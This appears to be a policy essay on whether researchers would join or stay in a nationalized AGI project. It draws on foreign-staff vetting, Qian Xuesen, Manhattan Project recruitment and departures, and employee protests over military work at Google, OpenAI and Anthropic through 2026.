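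Two cases cannot show how common theft is among foreign researchers. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that analysts such as Matt Sheehan think the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. Kraus adds that China is already close behind and can gain only a limited amount by copying. Both arguments are stronger for today's companies than for a project well ahead of China, because China could gain more by stealing from such a project.

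### Vetting people by what they can reach

Khawam and Schnabel accept that foreign staff can pose a risk, but they would not bar people by nationality. They propose building on the export rules that already restrict what foreign staff may see. Defence contractors and chipmakers comply with these rules through technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see what. Khawam and Schnabel want frontier labs to adopt such plans and to vet people more strictly as their access increases.

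For most staff, the lab would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, would also answer questions about their travel, business ties and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would go through checks close to those for a security clearance, then continuous vetting. A model can generate controlled information that is not in any stored file, so the lab would also log what staff typed into the model and what it produced.

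California law complicates vetting because it gives job candidates the right to see certain background reports, so a suspected foreign agent could learn what investigators knew about her. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 already lists help with vetting among the ways agencies can assist AI companies.

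In 2026, officials discussed barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether, according to a report cited by Just Security, but industry opposition kept the idea out of a June executive order. Commerce Department controls did cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from two models that month, but the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Permanent residents would gain most if the government relied on export rules instead of clearances, because export law treats them like citizens. At the lab in the earlier estimate, where 30% to 45% of the core could not get clearances, only the visa holders among them would need special handling. Under soft nationalization, the lab might then keep most of its foreign staff working.

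Chinese visa holders would gain less. They have no export exception comparable to the one for nationals of partner countries, so a lab might need a separate licence for each person and would have to keep that person away from controlled work while the application was pending. For technology on the military export list, American policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. Khawam and Schnabel concede that labs would probably have to exclude them from some tests of whether models can help make weapons. Those tests are part of a lab's safety work, so the project would lose some safety capacity even under this more lenient system.

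Khawam and Schnabel's proposal does not fully address the senators' fear of coercion. A researcher who has no suspicious ties when investigators check her may come under pressure a year later, and would have strong reasons to hide it. Repeated checks help, but they could miss a private threat to her parents. A government with a great deal to lose from one theft could reasonably treat Chinese citizenship as a serious risk for people who handle weights. It would have much less reason to exclude Canadians, whom the current clearance rule also bars.

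### Departures during the China Initiative

The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, offers some evidence of how researchers react when their government treats them as suspects. C4ISRNET reports that about 30% of its 77 cases concerned academics accused of hiding Chinese partnerships or funding, although often the rules did not require disclosure or the ties did not exist. Prosecutors dropped many of the charges against academics. The best-known person they convicted was Charles Lieber, an American-born Harvard chemist who lied about taking part in a Chinese recruitment programme.

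*Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) analysed a survey of about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61% had thought about leaving. A group that campaigns for Asian-American scholars ran the survey, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Data on where scientists worked also showed that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by about 75% after 2018, and that roughly two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably account for part of the increase.

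AI researchers were much less likely to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had published at NeurIPS in 2019 while working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. American institutions lost a little over 2% of the group a year during a period of prosecutions, visa delays and travel bans.

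The result suggests that hostility alone does not drive most established AI researchers out, but the 87% figure is a poor guide to how many Chinese staff a nationalized project would keep. These researchers did not need a clearance to stay in their fields, and 41 of them had jobs at American companies. If a project took over all frontier training, Chinese citizens would lose access to that work even if they wanted to stay.

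A few departures can also matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, was one of the ten who moved to China, though nobody had barred him from working in the United States. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download, and many American start-ups build on them.

The project would probably also find fewer Chinese recruits in future. According to an Economist tally cited by C4ISRNET, about 30% of NeurIPS authors educated in China were still working there in 2019, 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. Chinese labs have improved so much that a young researcher no longer has to emigrate to do frontier work. Even a generous exemption from the citizenship rule would do little to attract people who never come to the United States.

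### Qian Xuesen

People who warn against excluding foreign scientists often cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer who came from China in 1935 to study at MIT. He soon moved to the California Institute of Technology, where he joined a small group of rocket experimenters and later helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The government cleared him for secret work during the Second World War. In 1945 the Army sent him to Germany with the rank of colonel to question captured engineers, including Wernher von Braun. He applied for American citizenship in 1949.

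In June 1950, FBI agents questioned Qian about friends from the 1930s who they believed had belonged to a Communist Party cell. The agents thought Qian had belonged too, which he denied. The government revoked his clearance, and he could no longer do much of his research. Within weeks he decided to return to China. Officials feared what he would take with him, so customs agents seized his luggage and immigration officers detained him for about two weeks.

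The government then ordered his deportation as a Communist but also forbade him to leave because of what he knew. For five years he taught at Caltech under surveillance and could not travel freely outside Los Angeles County. In 1955 he got a letter out to a Chinese official asking for help, and Chinese diplomats raised his case in talks with the United States about Americans held in China. He sailed for home that September, five months after von Braun, who had built rockets for Nazi Germany, became an American citizen.

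In 1956 Qian became the first director of China's new missile academy. Its engineers began by copying a Soviet missile and launched their copy in 1960. In October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead at a test site in its western desert, and in 1970 it launched its first satellite. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep Qian from leaving, later called the US government's treatment of him "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

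Qian's case shows that excluding a scientist can do more harm than the loss of his work, because he may take his skills to a rival. His case cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, since he is famous because he was unusually able and the outcome was so bad for the United States. Most of the several thousand Chinese students in the country when the Communists took power in 1949 stayed, and many had long careers in American science.

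Qian's effect on China's missile programme is also hard to judge. The programme began with Soviet blueprints and advisers, and thousands of Chinese engineers worked on it. China would very probably have built missiles without him, though perhaps later. A researcher who left an American AI lab today might add less, because she would join companies that already train strong models. But Qian's knowledge was up to five years out of date when he sailed, while an AI researcher could use hers as soon as she arrived.

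Besides cutting off Qian's access to secrets, the government accused him of disloyalty, detained him, and kept him from either resuming his work or going home. A Chinese researcher excluded only by the citizenship rule would not be accused of anything, and if she kept a good job and her place in the green-card queue, she would have much less reason to leave than he did. Her position would be closer to his if the government closed the private labs and then tried to stop her from working abroad because of what she already knew.

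## Who refused, left or stayed in the Manhattan Project and later weapons programmes

The US government brought foreign-born physicists into the atomic bomb project during the war, but revoked Qian's clearance in 1950. Most of the physicists the Army wanted joined the project, and very few left before the bomb was finished. People who expect AI researchers to join a national project can cite this record. Sceptics can point to the months after the war, when the main laboratory lost about two-thirds of its staff.

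### Recruiting for Los Alamos

Recruiting was slow at first for the Manhattan Project's bomb-design laboratory, which opened at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in the spring of 1943 under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. This was partly because many of the best physicists were already working on radar at MIT. In January 1943 Oppenheimer reported that only one of the men he had approached had agreed to come, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. That man was Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist on leave at MIT. If someone hesitated, Oppenheimer or General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, wrote to tell him how important the sacrifice was.

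Isidor Rabi, another leading physicist at MIT, turned Oppenheimer down. He thought radar would do more to win the war, and he disliked the idea that three centuries of physics should end in a weapon of mass destruction. But he consulted for the laboratory throughout the war, so it is hard to say whether to count him as a refusal.

In 1943 the British invited Lise Meitner to join their team going to Los Alamos, and she refused, saying she would have nothing to do with a bomb. She and her nephew Otto Frisch had given the first correct explanation of nuclear fission. She was then a refugee in Stockholm with a poor position and little equipment, so she gave up a good deal by refusing. The Italian physicist Franco Rasetti, who had moved to Canada, also declined on moral grounds to work on the bomb. Such refusals were rare among the physicists the Allies approached.

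A larger group objected to the terms. Groves wanted the scientists to become Army officers, and Oppenheimer was willing to accept a commission. Rabi and Bacher thought research would suffer if people had to argue about physics with superior officers. On 1 February 1943 Oppenheimer warned James Conant, one of the government's chief science advisers, that physicists were united on this. If the Army insisted, he wrote, the laboratory would lose the men from MIT, and others who had already agreed to join might change their minds.

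Later that month, *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) confirmed Oppenheimer's appointment as scientific director. It offered a compromise in which the laboratory would begin as civilian and the scientists would take commissions no earlier than January 1944, when the dangerous work with explosives was due to start. Bacher accepted a job and at the same time submitted his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became military, but the Army never made the change. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow, 1973) records that the civilian staff worked for the University of California, which the government had chosen as contractor before it settled on the site.

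A few people with scarce skills changed what kind of employer the Manhattan Project would be, in wartime, by making demands before they joined. None of them was trying to stop the bomb. AI researchers who said they would refuse to join a government project might also be bargaining. A government that treated their refusal as final could lose people it might have kept by having a contractor run the laboratory or by choosing a different host agency.

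### Clearing people the Army distrusted

Today's citizenship rule would have kept Enrico Fermi out of the core of the project. He led the experiment that produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, but did not become an American citizen until July 1944. In 1940 Army intelligence advised against employing him on secret work, calling him a Fascist. It gave the same advice about Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Groves disliked Szilard so much that in October 1942 he drafted a letter asking the attorney general to intern Szilard as an enemy alien. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, refused to sign it, and Szilard kept his job.

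The British also bent their rules for Frisch. They had kept him and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Austria and Germany, from working on radar because it was too secret, which left them free to work out in 1940 that a uranium bomb was feasible. When Britain wanted to send Frisch to Los Alamos, it made him a citizen within days.

Oppenheimer was the hardest case to clear. His brother, his wife and several friends had been Communists. In *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols*, his 1954 letter answering charges against him, he conceded that he might well have looked close to the party but denied ever joining it. Army security officers did not want to clear him. In July 1943, when he had already been running the laboratory for months, Groves ordered them to issue the clearance without delay, regardless of the information they had, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project".

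These exceptions show that a government can keep people it badly needs if one official has the authority to overrule the vetting staff and is prepared to take the blame. They also carried risks. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and secret Communist who had become a British citizen in 1942, came with the British team and gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. Groves had relied on Britain's word that it had vetted him. But not every spy at Los Alamos was foreign-born. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also passed secrets from there, were born in New York.

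Hall and Greenglass both served in the Special Engineer Detachment, an Army unit of soldiers with scientific or technical training. The Army had drafted many of them out of college or graduate school, and they lived in barracks on a soldier's pay while civilians earned more for similar work. Los Alamos had about 1,600 of these soldiers at the end of the war. In *Manhattan District History*, an official account written just after the war, Truslow and Smith (1961) credit them with diligent and successful wartime work. After the war, they became indifferent to the laboratory and wanted only to go home.

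Most of the drafted soldiers who worked on the Manhattan Project apparently did not hold back their best work while the war lasted. This is some evidence against the worry that researchers drafted into an AGI project would do so. However, the soldiers mainly filled junior technical posts under civilian scientists who had chosen to be there, and for many the alternative was combat.

### Two departures

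Edward Condon, a theoretical physicist, came to Los Alamos as one of Oppenheimer's chief administrators and resigned a few weeks later, on 26 April 1943. Groves wanted to compartmentalize the project, so that people at each site knew only what their own work required. According to *Here's your damned organization chart*, a history of the laboratory's early months, Condon thought this would cut the laboratory off from the other sites its work had to fit with. The prospect of censored mail and isolation also troubled him.

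Condon left Los Alamos but stayed in the Manhattan Project. From August 1943 he headed the theoretical section at Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley (AIP's *Edward Condon*), which was developing a way to separate uranium for the bomb. The project had several sites with different conditions, so someone who could not stand one of them could work at another. An AGI project on a single secure site would be less able to keep people like him.

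Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came with the British team, and Groves had let him keep his Polish citizenship. He left for a different reason: he had wanted the Allies to have a bomb only so that Hitler could not safely use one. Forty years later, he publicly explained his departure for the first time in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985).

*Rotblat Account*, the part of Rotblat's essay reprinted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, traces his doubts to a dinner in March 1944 at the home of James Chadwick, who led the British team. Groves remarked there that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat is the only source for the remark, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge of the project. When it became clear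 towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave.

The laboratory's intelligence chief then showed Chadwick a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe with Chadwick's permission. Rotblat says the meetings had nothing to do with the project, but they broke a security rule. He could easily disprove many of the dated conversations in the file, and the intelligence chief admitted that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. A box with all his research notes and letters vanished on the train to New York, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

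Holdren's obituary *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds after it became clear that Germany would not get the bomb. The true number may be higher, since the official reason for Rotblat's departure was false and others may have left with similar cover stories. But a large group would almost certainly have been noticed in the eighty years since.

Many scientists had shared Rotblat's main reason for joining, and he asked why they stayed when it no longer applied. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these people were a minority and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work. Robert Wilson headed a research division at Los Alamos and organized a meeting there about the bomb's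 consequences. Decades later, he said he could not understand why he had not walked out when Germany surrendered. Nobody around him was talking about leaving at the time.

If AI researchers behave the same way, few of those who join a project to beat China will leave when its purpose changes. This would help the project keep its staff, but the threat of resignations would be a weak check on how the government used the results.

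### Petitions that never reached the president

Organized dissent came late and mostly from the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, had joined on condition that he could give senior officials his views on using the bomb before the government used it. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, Stimson's advisory group on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. When the news reached Chicago, Franck formed a committee of seven.

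Ten days later, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other countries. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, they argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement and start an arms race. They also wrote that fear of a German bomb had been the compelling reason for building one so fast. Army censors inked out some of the report's sentences.

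A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered a demonstration and advised on 16 June that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Interim Committee confirmed its recommendation on 21 June. Franck had secured the right to be heard, but this made no visible difference. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says it is unclear how far the administration ever discussed the Franck Report.

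Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to President Truman. His first version, dated 3 July, called atomic attacks on Japan unjustifiable and drew 59 signatures. He softened it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. Seventy people at Chicago signed it, including Szilard.

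Howard Gest, a young chemist at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, signed a related petition there and later searched the archives to find out what happened to it. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted about 152 signatures on three petitions, 67 of them from Oak Ridge. Military authorities stopped the Oak Ridge petition from circulating further. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller considered collecting signatures, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it.

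Szilard submitted the petition through official channels on 19 July. It passed through two other officials to Groves and reached Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the attack on Hiroshima. Stimson's staff decided that sending it on would serve no purpose, since the scientists had already been able to give their views through the panel. They filed it as secret, and the government did not declassify it until 1958.

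A poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July reflects opinion better than the petitions do, because it also recorded support for using the bomb. Fifteen per cent wanted to use it in whatever way would be most effective militarily. The largest group, 46%, wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, added the two groups and reported that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Later writers instead added the 46% to those who wanted a demonstration in the United States and reported that 72% favoured a demonstration.

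The signers took some personal risk. Lists from the Army's files, apparently compiled after the war, mark each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and give the dates many of them left the project. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), few signers later worked on weapons, because many could not get clearances and others still objected to the work. Groves looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard but found none.

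The petition's signers asked the government to limit its use of the bomb but did not threaten to stop work. Such a threat would have had little force at Chicago, which had already finished most of its work on the bomb. A strike at Los Alamos could have delayed the bomb, but the petition never circulated there.

### The exodus after August 1945

Los Alamos had about 3,000 staff at its wartime peak. By October 1945 it had close to 1,000, according to the laboratory's own history, *Los Alamos*. The heads of its technical divisions, including Fermi, Bacher, Wilson and the theorist Hans Bethe, all left between the start of November and 8 February 1946. Oppenheimer resigned as director in October, and Norris Bradbury, a physicist and naval officer, replaced him.

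Fewer people chose to give up weapons work than the fall in staff suggests. Many of those who left were soldiers awaiting discharge. University scientists were on leave from their jobs, and graduate students wanted to finish their degrees. Bradbury also planned to shrink the staff to about a third of its wartime size because there was too little housing for civilians with families.

Truslow and Smith report that some senior scientists left with strong convictions about classified work and atomic weapons, but that more of them thought the work should continue and were willing to help. Many came back as consultants. In August 1946, 57 visitors, some from other project laboratories, attended a six-day technical conference at Los Alamos.

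Pay also affected who stayed. The Army's local contracting office had treated the wartime pay scale as a maximum and usually refused salaries above it, though the laboratory thought the scale should be an average. After the war, universities and companies rebuilding their staffs offered much more. The laboratory had to waive the rules case by case until it got a new pay scale in February 1946. Even then, some scientists stayed for less than they could have earned elsewhere, because they liked the work and the countryside around Los Alamos, felt loyal to the laboratory, or thought the nation needed it.

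Living conditions made things worse. The water pipes froze for weeks that winter, and residents collected water in buckets from tank trucks. Groves responded with better housing and utilities. In May 1946 Bradbury announced that from September the laboratory would no longer pay for departing staff to travel home. Undecided staff had to choose whether to stay, and the staff stabilized.

Technical work at Los Alamos nearly stopped for a while, but the laboratory still supplied two slightly improved versions of the Nagasaki bomb for tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and they performed almost exactly as the earlier ones had. Most of the new division heads had long experience at the laboratory. Losing its leaders therefore did not stop it from making a weapon it already understood, although developing new designs was harder. By 1954 it again had about 3,000 employees (Los Alamos Science, 1983).

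### Bethe and the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb again raised the question of whether the best people would return. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller, who had worked on the idea of a hydrogen bomb since 1942, tried to recruit Bethe to help build one. Bethe wavered, then declined after talking with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with such weapons would leave behind. Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950. Within days, Bethe and 11 other physicists publicly asked the government to promise never to use the bomb first.

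After the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe started to reconsider his refusal to work on the hydrogen bomb. Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that seemed likely to work. Bethe reasoned that if Americans could find it, Soviet scientists could too. He also hoped to argue for disarmament from inside Los Alamos. He spent much of 1952 there working on the theory of the bomb, and later said he sometimes wished he had been a more consistent idealist.

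Teller complained that reluctance like Bethe's had delayed the programme. Bethe answered that nobody had a workable design before 1951, so more staff would not have produced a bomb sooner. He had an interest in saying so, but calculations by Ulam and others in 1950 had shown that Teller's original design would probably fail. Bethe, one of the best theorists alive, might still have found a workable design earlier if he had been working on it.

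Teller left Los Alamos in late 1951, after Bradbury chose someone else to run the project. The laboratory successfully tested the first full-scale device on 1 November 1952. Teller's departure did little damage because colleagues already had his idea and knew how to develop it, but it might have mattered much more a year earlier.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative pledge

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a system to shoot down nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Two years later physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell began circulating a pledge to neither seek nor accept money from the programme, which they considered technically unrealistic and likely to speed up the arms race. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments.

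Far more people signed this pledge than the 1945 petitions, and they were withholding their own work, but it seems to have had little effect on staffing. Officials said they had received thousands of research proposals from universities, more than they could fund. Most of the money went to defence companies and government laboratories, whose employees had mostly not signed. Many professors could also sign without losing anything, because they had other grants or worked in fields the programme did not need.

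The pledge's political effect is harder to judge. It helped show how many physicists doubted the programme, and Congress repeatedly gave the programme less money than Reagan asked for. But Congress was also worried about the deficit, and a 1987 study by the American Physical Society found that much of the technology would need a decade or more of research before anyone could tell whether it would work.

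A single specialist with inside knowledge could attract as much attention as thousands of signatures. In 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from a panel that paid him $1,000 a day to advise the Strategic Defense Initiative on computing. He published a detailed argument that nobody could trust the programme's software because nobody could test it under realistic conditions. His argument was hard to rebut, even though the programme could easily replace him on the panel. An AGI project might face the same problem if it lost a respected safety researcher and secrecy rules let her publish.

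### How similar an AGI project would be

In 1943 the United States was at war with Germany and its allies, and many of the project's émigré scientists had fled those countries. The United States and China are rivals but not at war, and their governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI. Some researchers think China is dangerous enough to justify a race, but few have the personal reasons to fear it that Bethe and Szilard had to fear Hitler. A war over Taiwan might change this quickly, as the Korean War changed Bethe's mind. Without one, researchers may behave more like those at Los Alamos in 1946, when the emergency had ended and people had other plans, than those in 1943.

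Pay was a minor issue during the war because most academic scientists earned roughly what they had earned before it. The post-war laboratory is a more useful comparison because it shows what happens when a government holds salaries below competing offers. The laboratory lost some of its best people and then waived its own rules, though some staff stayed for less money. Universities in 1946 were offering more tempting salaries, but frontier AI labs now pay many times the federal limits.

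Wartime physicists also had few attractive alternatives. Gest went to Chicago in 1942 because university research was "grinding to a halt", and a young man who turned down the project might end up in the infantry. Rabi and Condon, though, could refuse Los Alamos and still do important war work elsewhere. Many people left when the universities reopened. This fits the earlier argument that closing private frontier labs could fill an AGI project but would not keep people there for long. However, many AI researchers can now afford to stop working altogether, which few of the physicists could have done.

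The scientists at Los Alamos knew what they were building, because Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion within the site, but most workers at the Manhattan Project's huge plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, Washington, knew only their own tasks. This secrecy limited how many people could object, a point the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History makes about Szilard's petition. Researchers at frontier labs already know what AGI is and have argued about its dangers for years, so more of them would probably object before the project began. The project would then lose recruits at the start, when they would be hardest to replace, but the government would also have a chance to change its terms, as Groves did over the uniforms.

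## Protest and refusal at technology companies, from Project Maven to 2026

Since 2018, thousands of employees at technology companies have signed letters protesting their employers' military work, but very few have publicly resigned. The companies sold software to the government, and most of their staff kept doing the same jobs. No one had to go and work for the government. These disputes are therefore a better guide to soft nationalization, where people stay unless they choose to leave, than to a new laboratory that would have to recruit them.

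### Project Maven

Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven in 2017. It supplied software that picked out objects and people in video from surveillance drones, so that analysts could review it faster. Google described the technology as non-offensive, but the footage helped the military choose targets.

By early April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The signatories, who included dozens of senior engineers, wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the contract. By mid-May nearly 4,000 had signed, and Gizmodo (2018) reported the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration*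 (2018) reported that around a dozen had left.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees that spring. Nearly 5% of them signed the letter, and about 0.014% resigned, or about one in 330 signers. Others may have left for the same reason without saying so, but even ten times as many resignations would have been less than 0.2% of the staff.

Google still gave way. In June it announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In October it stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

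A smaller refusal at Google may be more relevant to an AGI project. In *Google Engineers Refused to Build Security Tool to Win Military Contracts*, Bergen (2018) reported for Bloomberg that nine engineers in the cloud business had declined to build an "air gap", which physically separates a customer's data from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to win more sensitive military work, but postponed it. The nine stopped the work without having to resign. A team in an AGI project could likewise block a single task, such as removing a model's safeguards for weapons work, if nobody else knew how to do it.

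The Pentagon lost little when Google withdrew. The Maven contract was worth a few million dollars, and Palantir took over the work. Investment in the work has since grown to $13 billion, according to The Next Web. Another company could learn to analyse drone video, but a similar refusal might do an AGI project much more harm, because Palantir could not take over the training of a frontier model at short notice.

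### What became of Google's pledge

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that managers had also learned from the episode and shut down many internal mailing lists and the company's internal social network. She said this made it harder for staff to organize.

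Other protests achieved less, even at first. In 2019 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $480 million contract to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from democratically elected governments. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. People who cite Maven alone therefore tend to overstate what a petition can do.

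Google still turns down some military work. On 11 February 2026 it told the government that it was leaving a programme on drone swarms. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but The Next Web reports that Bloomberg saw records showing an internal ethics review had taken place before the decision. Google gave notice about two weeks before staff began that year's main letters on military AI, so the letters can't have caused the decision.

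### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over the terms of its military work. The department began using the company's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

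In late February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept its terms. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered an end to its government contracts. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. The Pentagon had again found another supplier quickly, this time for a frontier model.

On 4 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designations let the department bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged them in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck one down, finding that the department had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements.

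On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other supply chain risk designation by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks it considered necessary.

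In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

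The majority's reasoning might also affect individual researchers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it relied partly on Anthropic having trained the model and being able, in theory, to send it updates. Someone who trains models for a government project could change them in similar ways. Security officials who applied the same reasoning might hesitate to clear researchers who had publicly opposed some military uses, much as some signers of Szilard's petition later had trouble getting clearances. This is speculative, and the clearance guidelines do not list lawful protest as a concern.

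Kevin Roose, co-host of the podcast *Hard Fork*, worried that the dispute was "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalizing the AI companies, Futurism reported. The dispute tested how a company would respond to government pressure. It gave the government much less evidence of what researchers would do if the government wanted to employ them, because they could support Anthropic without changing jobs or giving up any pay.

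### Letters at OpenAI and Google

As Anthropic's deadline approached, employees of its rivals signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged their leaders to keep refusing to let the department use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. On the day of the deadline, 176 people from Google and 47 from OpenAI had signed (Lee, 2026). By 10 March the total was nearly 900 (Fortune, 2026). Nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed soon after the company announced its own deal, according to Hvylya, citing The Atlantic.

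Google had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, so 800 signatures would be about 0.4% of its staff. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees, 100 signatures would be 2%. The true shares of current staff may be slightly lower because former employees could also sign, but some people who agreed with the letter probably did not sign it. When the letter had about 450 signatures, only about half the signers had given their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

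OpenAI's leaders said their contract protected the same two limits, but they accepted the "all lawful use" language that Anthropic had rejected. After staff and customers protested, Sam Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and reopened the terms. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the new wording was significantly better on surveillance but said it did not address autonomous weapons, according to a Fortune report from 3 March 2026. Staff pressure seems to have led to a partial concession, although boycotts of ChatGPT may have mattered as much.

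At least one senior OpenAI employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics hardware, resigned. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human approval "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI later pointed out that she was not a researcher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026).

Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon on 27 April (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for any lawful purpose. The contract includes language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this language does not bind the Pentagon. Bullock reads the contract as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block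 a lawful use.

Close to 600 Google employees had signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. That is roughly 0.5% of the workforce, about a ninth of the share that signed the Maven letter. Part of the difference may be that fewer people knew about the contract. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues were unaware of it because managers had never clearly announced it. Laura Nolan thought that layoffs and the prospect of AI replacing engineers had weakened employees' position since 2018.

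Shares of the whole workforce also don't show where in the company the objectors worked. If all 1,000 signers worked at Google DeepMind, and it had 7,000 employees, they would be 14% of its staff. Nobody has published a breakdown by team, so the share among people who train frontier models could be well above or well below Google's average.

Two people are known to have left Google over its military work in the months after the deal. One was Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, whose resignation became public in July. The other was René Mayrhofer, a senior figure in Android security. In June he told colleagues that he was a pacifist and would not personally work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare. He also said that, unlike many colleagues, he did not depend on Google financially because he held a professorship in Austria, according to TechSpot.

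Most of those who objected stayed. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of his position and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. People who feel this way may stay but do worse work.

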